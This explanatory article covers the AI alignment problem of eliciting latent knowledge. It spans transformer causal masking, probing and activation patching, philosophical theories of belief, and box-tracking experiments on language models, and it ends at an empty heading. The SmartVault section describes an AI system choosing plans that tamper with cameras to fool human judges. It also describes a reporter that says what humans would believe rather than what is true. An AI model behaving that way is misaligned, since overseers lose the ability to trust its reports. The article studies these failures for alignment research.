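# Eliciting latent knowledge from models that compute answers only when queried

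## Latent knowledge and the order in which a transformer computes

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Latent knowledge is what a trained model knows but does not state in its ordinary output. A solution would be a way to train models to report this knowledge when asked. Researchers disagree about what "knows" requires here, and much of the subject depends on which definition is used.

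In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation. They had in mind future systems whose plans people cannot check. Much of the experimental work since then has used language models, which process the text before a question without any information about the question. Some answers may therefore not exist anywhere in the model until it processes the question.

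### The SmartVault

The ARC report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators operated by an AI system. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches through many action sequences and executes one that scores well.

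Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge them by the footage alone. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture therefore scores as well as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that defeats them too.

Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after tampering had stopped the camera from showing the room, and it could hardly have done so if nothing in its computation tracked the tampering. They therefore propose attaching a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's computation for figuring out the situation and answers questions about it in words. However, training could produce a reporter that gives the answers a human viewer of the footage would believe. When it announced the report, ARC described the core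 difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The report gives only informal criteria for recognising clear cases of knowledge, with no formal definition, but it is specific about the order of events. In its main test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. Given the first part of the video and the actions, the predictor infers a joint probability distribution over all the other variables, including whether a robber tampers with the camera, and takes its forecast from that distribution. ARC's problem statement specifies a model that answers a question "after producing all other outputs". The predictor has therefore worked out the situation before anyone asks about it, so an honest reporter has something definite to translate.

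Christiano and colleagues chose the Bayes net for its simplicity and expected real predictors to be messier. A language model's architecture partly determines whether it also finishes its computation before the question is asked. The rest has to be tested by experiment.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

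A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each vector separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel that layers write to and later layers read from. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless another removes it. Each token in the input has its own stream, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also emphasises. After the last layer, unembedding converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

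Training sets a transformer's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, and they make up the residual stream. As Lincroft and colleagues note, a single run can use only the pre-trained weights and the text in the prompt. To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the input and runs again.

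### Causal masking

A short text will serve as the running example. It is a cut-down variant of the texts that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave to several language models:

> The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2. Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the

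A correct continuation lists the peach, the apple and the watch. The last sentence is the query, which here means any input that calls for a particular answer, whether it is a question, a sentence to complete or a statement to judge.

Causal masking restricts attention in these models so that a token can draw on itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones. For each pair of tokens, the attention mechanism computes a score for how strongly token i should draw on token j. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024) expresses the restriction as a number M added to that score. M is 0 if token j is token i itself or comes before it, and minus infinity if token j comes later. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into proportions. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later tokens contribute nothing.

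The consequence builds up layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends on token i alone. In the first layer, attention mixes in vectors from positions 1 to i, and the MLP adds no information from elsewhere, so the result depends on tokens 1 to i. The second layer again reads only positions 1 to i, and each of those vectors depends on nothing later than token i. The same step applies at every further layer. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the activation at position i after layer ℓ, then for every ℓ

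h(i, ℓ) = a function of tokens 1, …, i and the weights.

Changing the last sentence of the box text to "Box 2 contains the" leaves every activation up to the full stop after "Put the watch into Box 1" the same. The two runs first differ at the box number in the query, so all computation specific to the queried box has to happen there or later. Engineers already exploit this property. Katz and colleagues note that a service can process a long, fixed set of instructions once, store the result and reuse it for whatever a user asks next.

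Here, "before" and "after" refer to position in the text, not to time. A transformer processes the whole prompt in parallel, including the query, and the attention mask determines which computations can depend on which others.

The order in which a transformer reads its prompt can measurably reduce its accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models the prompt twice in a row, so that they read the material again after seeing the question. They tested seven models from early 2025 on seven benchmarks, some in more than one arrangement, and told the models not to reason in writing. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. On a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the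 same length with full stops did not help, so length alone does not explain the gains. Gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it, as one would expect given the causal mask. When the models were allowed to reason step by step, the advantage almost disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues note that written reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already provides some of the repetition.

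Katz and colleagues tested the effect of the mask by fine-tuning seven models twice on the same data, once with ordinary causal masking and once with a mask that let tokens within the user's prompt attend to each other in both directions. With the second mask, average accuracy on a set of commonsense reasoning tests was higher for all seven models. It rose from 63.3% to 68.6% for the smallest Llama model, but by only about one point for Llama-3.1-8B. On one of the eight tests, which asks for the best continuation of a story, four of the seven models got worse. Making the question available while the model processes earlier text therefore often improves accuracy, but sometimes only slightly, and not always.

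The masking argument covers decoder-only models, which *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) says make up most modern large language models. It does not cover models such as BERT, where every token can read every other, or designs that lift the mask over the prompt. The mask also blocks only information about the actual question, so a model can still prepare for likely ones. It could in principle keep a list of every box's contents and update it sentence by sentence, in case someone asks.

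### Reading activations and changing them

To find out whether a model does keep such a list, one has to look at its activations. The commonest instrument is the probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. In the box example a researcher would run the model on many texts, record the activation x at a chosen token and layer, and label each text by whether the apple ends up in Box 1. A linear probe then fits a list of weights w such that

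P(apple in Box 1 | x) = σ(x · w),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is ordinary logistic regression, and *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the same form. High accuracy on new texts shows that the property is decodable: a simple reader can recover it from that place. The result needs checking, because a probe can score well by memorising which words occur. Researchers therefore also train probes on control tasks, which assign random labels to word types, and compare the scores, a practice that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reviews.

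Activation patching changes some of a model's activations to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some activations during a run with stored activations from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the Eiffel Tower answer in the Colosseum sentence. If the output stays "Rome", the information that matters was somewhere else.

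A probe shows what information can be extracted from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, a distance, and the identity of the bracket due to close next (the "top of stack"). Erasing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket destroyed it.

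Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens, but patching those tokens flipped the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the same tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A probe's success or failure is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model uses a piece of information at that point.

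*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe that classifies statements as true or false. Components chosen with the help of activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the components closest to the probe's direction. Closeness to the probe's direction was therefore not the best guide to what drives the model's behaviour.

### Where an answer can be before the question

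With these distinctions in hand, "the model knows the answer" can describe at least three situations.

The answer may be a fact learned in training and held in the weights. For example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" because training has set its weights to produce that output. Before it receives a prompt, the model has these weights but no activations.

Alternatively, the activations may represent the answer before the question comes. Lincroft and colleagues show this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step at a middle layer to see which tokens the unfinished vector is closest to. At the word "Tower", after layer 20, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Because of masking, this state cannot depend on any later word, so it would have been the same if the sentence had gone on to ask about the tower's height. Patching it into the Colosseum sentence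 changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris", so the model could use the information. The fact about Paris came from the weights, but by the word "Tower" it was also in the activations. The two situations differ in the model's state at a given moment, and a fact can move from the first to the second. The SmartVault story assumes the second, in which the predictor's inferred picture already includes the tampering when the question comes.

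The remaining possibility is that the model computes the answer on demand, so no activation represents it until a query triggers the steps that produce it. The contents of Box 1 may be an example. The model cannot have learned them in training, because someone made the text up. If the model keeps a running list of what all the boxes contain, its activations represent the answer by the last full stop before the query. If it does not, it computes the answer while processing "Box 1 contains the", and Tang and colleagues concluded that the models they studied did this.

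Before the query, such a model has activations that record something about the separate sentences, and weights that can combine the relevant records once the query names a box. A probe trained to read the contents of Box 1 at this stage would have no target, because the model has not yet computed that list. An honest reporter would have no finished answer to translate, even though the model is about to give the right one. If the contents of Box 1 are not represented anywhere in the model until the query, it is unclear what there is to elicit before then.

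## What it can mean to know an answer not yet computed

People also answer questions they have never considered. An adult asked whether Norway has more than forty chairs will say yes at once, though she has almost certainly never thought about it before. Philosophers have long argued over whether she believed it before she was asked. Computer scientists took up the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to say what a reasoning program knows. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about Box 1.

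### Stored beliefs and dispositions to believe

An adult can have only a few of her beliefs at the front of her mind at once, according to *Belief*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while the person is thinking of it or using it, and dispositional the rest of the time. In a language model, an answer is occurrent if the activations represent it during the current run, and dispositional if they do not but a suitable query would produce it.

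"Dispositional" in this broad sense covers two conditions that Robert Audi separated in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A person has a dispositional belief if she has already formed it and can retrieve it from memory. She has a mere disposition to believe if she has not yet formed the belief but would on considering the matter. Someone who learned at school that Oslo is the capital of Norway has had that dispositional belief ever since, but her belief about the chairs began when someone asked. The two cases look alike from outside because both produce a quick and confident answer, but in the first she retrieves a belief and in the second she forms one.

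On this distinction, computation on demand looks like a disposition to believe. If Tang and colleagues are right about their models, the activations before the query hold only records of the separate sentences, and the model assembles the list when queried rather than retrieving it. The best argument for drawing the line here is that if being able to work out an answer counted as believing it, there would be no obvious stopping point. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out the product of any two three-digit numbers. If that ability were belief, she would hold more than 400,000 beliefs about such products, almost none of which she has ever thought about.

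The best case for the opposite verdict comes from dispositionalism, a family of theories on which believing something is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which a person believes P if she is inclined to do what would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. They note that such a theory requires no particular structure inside the believer. If a model would list the right contents when asked about Box 1, name Box 1 when asked where the watch is, and reject the statement that Box 1 is empty, a dispositionalist has little reason to deny that it has the belief merely because it computes the list only when asked. The rival view, representationalism, ties belief to what is inside the believer's head. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most contemporary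 philosophers of mind probably hold some version of it.

Dispositionalists also have an answer to the multiplication worry. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, follows Gilbert Ryle in holding that a belief consists of many tendencies. Believing that the ice is thin includes tending to say so, to agree when others say so and to object when they deny it. On this view, being ready to answer one question in one form is not enough for belief. A person who can multiply has only a few of the relevant tendencies for any particular product, while the model just described has many of them for Box 1.

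Audi's distinction is also hard to apply to a transformer. In people, remembering and working something out seem to be different processes, but a transformer has to compute even "Paris" from its weights. If passing a prompt about France through many layers counts as retrieval, it is not obvious why combining the records about Box 1 should count as something else. The difference seems to be that training has already shaped the weights to produce "Paris" in particular, whereas nothing specific to the finished Box 1 list exists anywhere before the query. But a model could store half-finished results, so this makes the boundary a matter of degree.

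Whether a model has already computed an answer or would compute it only when queried matters a great deal for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe can only read a state that exists. The distinction makes no difference for predicting what the model will output.

### Implicit belief and logical omniscience

In Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), an agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. If a model explicitly believes what the box text states, then it implicitly believes what follows about the contents of Box 1, even if it has never computed them.

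The trouble is how much follows. On the best-known formal theory, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out, a belief state is a set B of possible worlds, the ones that are compatible with everything the agent believes. Write P for the set of worlds in which a statement is true. The agent believes the statement if it is true in every world in B, that is, if

B ⊆ P.

If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is, so P ⊆ Q. If the agent believes P, then B ⊆ P, so B ⊆ Q. The agent therefore believes every consequence of its beliefs. Mathematical truths hold in all possible worlds, so every agent believes all of them, including the prime factorization of every number. This is called the problem of logical omniscience.

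Levesque avoided logical omniscience for explicit belief by replacing worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. An agent can then explicitly believe "p" and "if p then q" without explicitly believing "q". This is because "if p then q" amounts to "not p, or q" in his logic, so a situation in which p is both true and false satisfies both beliefs without making q true.

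The formal repair works, but it is hard to say what such a situation is supposed to be. Wolfgang Schwarz raised this objection in 2026 against models that use impossible worlds. He once overlooked that his own chess move allowed an easy checkmate, and he asks which impossible situation he took to be possible. He finds no answer plausible, including a situation where his opponent could not move a bishop, and concludes that his problem was one of access rather than ignorance. Levesque's contradictory situations are open to the same objection, because a model that fails to combine two sentences about Box 1 is not treating as possible a world in which the apple both is and is not there.

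It is tempting to count only the obvious consequences of what an agent holds. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this fails if a single set of degrees of belief describes the agent. Let q(A) be the agent's degree of belief in sentence A. If A entails B, a reasonable agent should be at least as confident of B as of A, so q(A) ≤ q(B). Now take a proof in which every line obviously follows from the one before. Respecting each step gives

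q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). The agent has respected the entailment from the first line to the last, however hard it was to see. Working out the contents of Box 1 takes only a few obvious steps, so it would do no harm to credit a model with them. A long proof also consists of obvious steps, though, and the theory gives no reason to stop before its end.

### Algorithmic knowledge

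Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a computational repair in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They describe an agent by its data d together with an algorithm A that it uses to answer questions. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "?". There are then two notions of knowledge:

- Implicit knowledge, Kφ: φ is true in every state of the world compatible with d.
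- Algorithmic knowledge, Xφ: A(φ, d) = "yes".

An algorithm A is sound if it returns "yes" only where Kφ holds and "no" only where Kφ does not hold. The agent's limits are built into A. For example, a procedure limited to one second returns "?" if it hasn't finished by then. An agent can therefore know φ and "if φ then ψ" without knowing ψ, because its procedure ran out of time. Explaining this doesn't require a contradictory situation.

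*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a small machine of this kind. It receives two logical formulas, transforms the first by a fixed rule, and reports an entailment if it reaches the second before its time runs out. It can report that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, yet fail to report that s₁ entails s₃ because the longer derivation takes too long.

This account covers answers computed on demand, since Xφ does not require φ to be in the data already. For a language model, d can be the text so far, and A can be a run of the network on that text followed by the query. A model that will answer correctly about Box 1 then knows the answer before anyone asks. But a single pass through the network, the same network with a thousand tokens of written working, and the network with a calculator are three different algorithms. Each gives a different X, so "what the model knows"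 has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much computation is allowed.

The soundness condition is hard to apply in practice. Language models make mistakes, so under a strict reading they would have no algorithmic knowledge. Without any such condition, though, a procedure that returned "yes" to everything would count as knowing every truth and many falsehoods. Anyone applying the definition to real models therefore has to accept some standard of reliability over a range of questions, and the choice of range affects whether a model counts as knowing an answer.

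A second difficulty, more directly relevant to elicitation, is that the algorithm only judges complete statements, which can be far easier than finding the answer. Let N be the product of two primes of 500 digits each. No known method would find these primes from N on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. But if the statement already names them, an algorithm with a calculator can multiply them and return "yes" almost immediately. Taken literally, the definition implies that the agent knows the factorisation of N, even though it could not produce the factors if asked. Whether the agent knows something therefore depends on the form of the question as well as on the agent's data and algorithm.

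### Access that depends on the question

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, build their account around this dependence. They begin with an example from the early 1980s, when hackers prized reverse phone books, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contained the same listings as an ordinary one, but it let a hacker find the name behind a number without reading hundreds of pages.

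Human memory works similarly. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot come up with her name. If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say that he does not believe it, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

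Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which they define as a choice situation for the agent, with the information immediately available to the agent in it. Jack's table, slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can access |
|---|---|
| Jack hears a name and has to supply the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
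| Jack hears an apartment number and has to supply the name | Nothing relevant |

An entry in the right-hand column does not imply that Jack had represented the information beforehand. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who only wants a book to ship quickly does not care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Similarly, a model that can list the contents of Box 1 when asked has access to them under that condition, whether it kept a running list or assembled one on the spot.

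Elga and Rayo also consider a reply in the spirit of Audi, that Jack has no belief about 23-H until the right question brings one about. They ask what in his earlier state explains why one question works so quickly. If nothing does, his memories are not part of that state, which is hard to accept. If the explanation is a stored memory that becomes a belief on recall, one still has to say which questions allow him to recall it, and that amounts to an access table. This is a good argument that relativity to questions cannot be avoided, but it does not undermine Audi's distinction. A table records what the agent can deliver and leaves open what mechanism produces it, as Elga and Rayo stress. A researcher who wants to read the answer from activations before the query needs to know the mechanism.

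It is hard to decide how finely to divide the conditions. If every exact wording had its own row, the table would be a long list of outputs and would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to describe them systematically. They would ascribe a belief when the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, rather than whenever it appears in at least one row. By that standard, one prompt that draws out the right answer is weak evidence of belief, even if it proves that the answer is accessible under that prompt.

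Elga and Rayo took the idea of divided information from Stalnaker, who illustrated accessibility with a machine that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* examines at length. The machine receives two integers. Component A computes whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together, their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but no output of the machine depends on it. Stalnaker then adds component C, an exclusive-or gate that combines the two results, so the machine's output now depends on whether the sum is odd or even. He says the machine had this information only implicitly before the gate was added.

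A model with separate records about Box 1 resembles the machine with the gate already installed but idle, since its weights can combine the records once the query names the box. Stalnaker's machine also suggests how an elicitation method could mislead. If someone trains a reporter on the outputs of A and B, the reporter may learn to combine them as the gate would. Its answers about the sum would be correct, although the original machine never computed the sum's parity. Usable information, the term researchers use for what a reader with a given amount of computing power can extract, can therefore exceed what the system itself has worked out.

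*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts from Bjerring and Tang an objection to the fragmented picture that again relies on a chain of obvious steps. In the 2021 version of their theory, Elga and Rayo assign each row of a table its own probability function, which obeys the ordinary laws of probability. New batches of obvious logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts from row to row. But suppose that in one condition the agent can see both that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃. That row's probability function then already respects the entailment from s₁ to s₃, even though the agent may be unable to see it. The problem of omniscience therefore remains within each row.

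The time-limited machine avoids this problem because its abilities depend on how many steps it can carry out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* accordingly defines access through behaviour. A system has access to information i, in condition c and for the purpose of behaviour b, if it is disposed to make b depend on i in c. This seems the most workable version for language models, and it combines well with algorithmic knowledge. The elicitation condition then has to include the wording, the surrounding context, the computing budget and the method of reading the answer. With these fixed, an experimenter can vary the fact and see whether the answer varies with it.

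### ARC's informal criteria

Christiano and colleagues needed a notion of knowledge for the narrower purpose of testing proposed solutions to ELK. They look for counterexamples, in which a model gives answer A although it knew that a different answer A′ was better. They do not expect a formal definition of "knew" before the problem is solved, and they leave the final decision to human judgement. An appendix lists features that together strongly suggest knowledge.

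Several of these features ensure that the question is fair. It must be unambiguously about something in the real world, called Z, and A and A′ must be very different answers. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand everything relevant about how people use the language.

The remaining features concern training and computation. They refer to the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are and that training is meant to reduce.

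- Z must matter to the loss, so that different outputs would have been better if Z had been different.
- Some feature of the model's computation must correlate robustly with Z, and this correlation must be causally responsible for the model achieving a lower loss.
- On the particular input, the model's outputs must receive a significantly lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than they would if A were the better answer. The same feature of the computation must be the reason.

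In the SmartVault, Z could be whether a robber has tampered with the camera. This passes because tracking the tampering improves the predictor's forecasts. A trace of the tampering that a probe could decode would not pass if it never helped the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues do not call these features necessary, and they can even imagine a case with all of them in which the model intuitively did not know. The list is therefore most useful for identifying clear cases, and most answers computed on demand are not clear cases. Before the query, the separate records in the box text's activations, taken jointly, count as "a feature of the computation" that correlates with the contents of Box 1, because the contents are a function of those records. But if every function of the activations is allowed, the digits of N also correlate perfectly with its prime factors.

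The causal condition rules out saying that a model knows N's factors if it cannot factor N, because the correlation between N's digits and its factors does not help that model. The correlation between the records and the contents of Box 1 does help, but only once a query leads the model to combine the records. Whether the model meets the condition before the query depends on whether "responsible for a lower loss" refers to this run so far or to the model's performance over all of training. Christiano and colleagues' wording allows both readings.

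Elsewhere, the ELK report comes close to the problem of answers the predictor has not worked out, in a plan that involves asking an AI how things would have gone if someone had acted differently. The report says that the system must in some sense be reasoning about the answers, but that obtaining them may be a further step beyond ELK. Its formal goal also requires the model that answers questions to run in about the same time as the original, so a solution to ELK would not have to factor N.

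### Telling beliefs from other representations

All of this assumes that a model believes an answer once it represents it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) dispute that in *Are Language Models Rational?*, starting from the claim that carrying information is not the same as believing it. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

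Even a genuine representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but if she believed it, her belief would be defective simply because it was false. Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs differ from other representations in having truth as their standard of correctness. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, sets a different standard. An inaccurate internal model of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better than an accurate one. They conclude that a model that has only been pre-trained may have no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed and accurate representation of the world.

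Fine-tuning can change this, in their view. When people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness and training adjusts the weights to match, truth can become part of the standard for the model's internal states. But raters can only reward what they take to be true, so where they are mistaken, training favours the mistake. Christiano and colleagues worry about this failure, and describe a reporter that learns to say what a human observer would believe. Fine-tuning for truthfulness may instead make the raters' approval the standard for those states.

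The dispute matters less for the criteria of Christiano and colleagues, which do not require any state of the model to have truth as its standard of correctness. A pre-trained model's representation of the weather could meet them if it tracks the weather and thereby improves the model's predictions. Hofweber and colleagues would say that such a state carries information and represents the world but is not a belief. Such a state may still be enough for someone who only wants to learn the weather from the model.

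The objection is stronger when several representations could each be the model's answer. A predictor that forecasts how people will react benefits from representing what they think as well as what is true. Christiano and colleagues mention the danger that a search for a neuron representing the diamond might instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond". Similarly, the box text could also include the sentence "Anna thinks the watch is in Box 2." The activations might then represent the watch in both places, and a probe could correctly detect either representation. Identifying the model's own answer requires examining how the model uses each one and whether its link to the facts holds when Anna is wrong. This is harder when answers are computed on demand, because a query about the watch may trigger one computation and a query about Anna another, and neither representation exists to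 be compared before the queries are made.

### Four cases

The table gives the verdicts on a model that has not yet received the query. In the capital example, the text before the query does not mention France. N is again the product of two 500-digit primes.

| Case | Audi's distinction | Implicit belief | Algorithmic knowledge | Access relative to a condition | ELK criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
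| Paris is the capital of France | Dispositional belief, held in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for questions that bring it out | Met in runs where the fact improves the output |
| The contents of Box 1 | Disposition to believe | Yes | Yes | Yes, when asked about Box 1 | Unclear before the query, largely met during the answer |
| 17 × 43 = 731 | Depends on whether the model memorised it | Yes | Depends on the budget | Depends on the budget and the wording | Met during the answer, if one treats the product as a fact that varies between prompts |
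| The prime factors of N | Neither | Yes | Yes for checking them, no for finding them | Only when the query supplies them | Not met |

The prime factors are the clearest example of why implicit belief is too generous. It counts all four answers as known, so it does not distinguish a fact that a model can state at once from one that nobody could obtain from it. The split within algorithmic knowledge arises because the definition covers judging a statement but not producing one. An access table handles this more naturally, with one row for "find the factors" and another for "check these factors", like the two rows for Jack.

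Two models could give the same correct answer to 17 × 43 and still differ under Audi's distinction, because one may have memorised the product in training while the other multiplies. Neither algorithmic knowledge nor an access table distinguishes them, as long as both answer within the budget. ARC's criteria are hard to apply here because they depend on how the loss would change if the fact were different, and 17 × 43 could not have been anything but 731. Defining Z as "the product of the two numbers in the prompt" avoids this problem, since Z then changes from prompt to prompt and one can check whether some feature of the computation changes with it. The criteria also require a fact about the real world, which a product satisfies only loosely, for example as the number of tiles on a 17 by 43 floor.

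There is broad agreement about the capital of France, with one complication about timing. Christiano and colleagues' criteria concern the computation on a given input. While the model processes a text about plumbing, its computation may have nothing to do with Paris, so the criteria have nothing to apply to, even though the model could answer "Paris" if asked next. The model may still know the capital, because the criteria are not necessary conditions. Hofweber and colleagues would add that if the model has only been pre-trained, its weights may hold information in the way a dictionary does.

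The accounts differ most on Box 1. Under implicit belief, algorithmic knowledge and access tables, the model knows the answer before the query, either because the answer follows from the text or because the model would produce it if asked. On Audi's distinction, the model is only disposed to form the belief, because no state with that content exists yet. An experiment can establish whether the list exists before the query, but it can't decide between these uses of "know". If a model did keep such a list, the answer would already be occurrent at the last full stop, and most of the disagreement about Box 1 would disappear.

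## How models answer questions about a situation described in the prompt

The text about Box 1 comes from an experiment that tested whether language models keep a list of what each box contains. Tang and colleagues wrote texts with seven boxes, at most three objects in each, and up to twelve operations that put a new object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. They used Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without further training. In the main experiments, the models completed the last sentence with no instructions or worked examples.

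### Testing for a running record

One hypothesis was that the model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads. In that case, by the end of the text a single vector should encode where every object is, whichever box the query names. The other was that the model keeps no such record and gathers the contents of one box once the query names it.

Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes for the 100 objects that could occur in the texts. The input to each probe is the residual stream at the final "the", just before the model has to name an object.

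- A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes holds a particular object, or that no box does. In the running example, the apple's probe should output "Box 1" even if the query is about Box 2.
- A local probe predicts whether the object is in the queried box.
- A mention probe predicts whether the object appears anywhere in the text.

Most of the 100 objects are missing from any given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "not present". The researchers therefore computed a "non-trivial" accuracy, which counts only the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, this accuracy stayed below 0.3 for the global probes (chance is about 0.12) and reached nearly 0.9 for the local probes (chance is about 0.5). The mention probes also did well. So the activations at the final token encode which objects the text mentions and which of them are in Box 1, but linear probes recover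 little about where the others are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

This supports the second hypothesis, but the final "the" comes after the query, when the model needs little information about the other boxes. The model could have stored a full record at earlier tokens without copying it to that one. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop just before the query, and their probes did worse there than at "the".

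A record could also be spread over several tokens. For example, the number in "Put the watch into Box 1" could carry the updated contents of Box 1 for a later query. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the box numbers in the operations. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes detected only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of their detections were correct. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. CodeLlama's figures were still only 36% and 9% at the box number inside the query, but they were 63% and 57% for local probes at the final "the", so the model seems to assemble the list at the last token.

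Tang and colleagues trained the probes at the operations only on the last layer, which weakens that test. They chose this layer because the probes at "the" had worked best near the end of the network. But at "the" the model has to predict an object's name, whereas after "Put the watch into Box 1" it only has to predict a full stop. A record in the middle layers could therefore have faded by the last one.

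### Testing for step-by-step updates across layers

A model that starts working out what Box 1 contains only at the query could still process the operations in order as the final token passes through the layers. In the running example, Box 1 first holds the peach, then the peach and the apple, and finally the peach, the apple and the watch. If the model worked through these states in order, probes for the earliest state should do best in early layers, and probes for later states in later layers.

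Tang and colleagues trained separate probes for the past and final contents of the queried box and tested them on texts that the model had completed correctly. The past contents were decodable in about the same layers as the final contents, rather than in sequence. They were decoded less accurately, as one would expect if the probes were picking up the final contents, which include many of the same objects. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same result. The researchers concluded that the models collect the relevant information in parallel.

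These models were often wrong about the boxes, however. On queries about non-empty boxes, CodeLlama-13B listed exactly the right contents in at most 28.5% of cases, with accuracy varying by the number of operations that affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56% with empty boxes included. Instructions and two worked examples raised Llama's accuracy after one relevant operation from 28.8% to 91.3%, but the probes for a running record used the plain texts, without these additions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that tracks boxes reliably would keep a record. Some of Tang and colleagues' other tests suggest that worked examples may change how a model does the task.

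### How the query finds the answer

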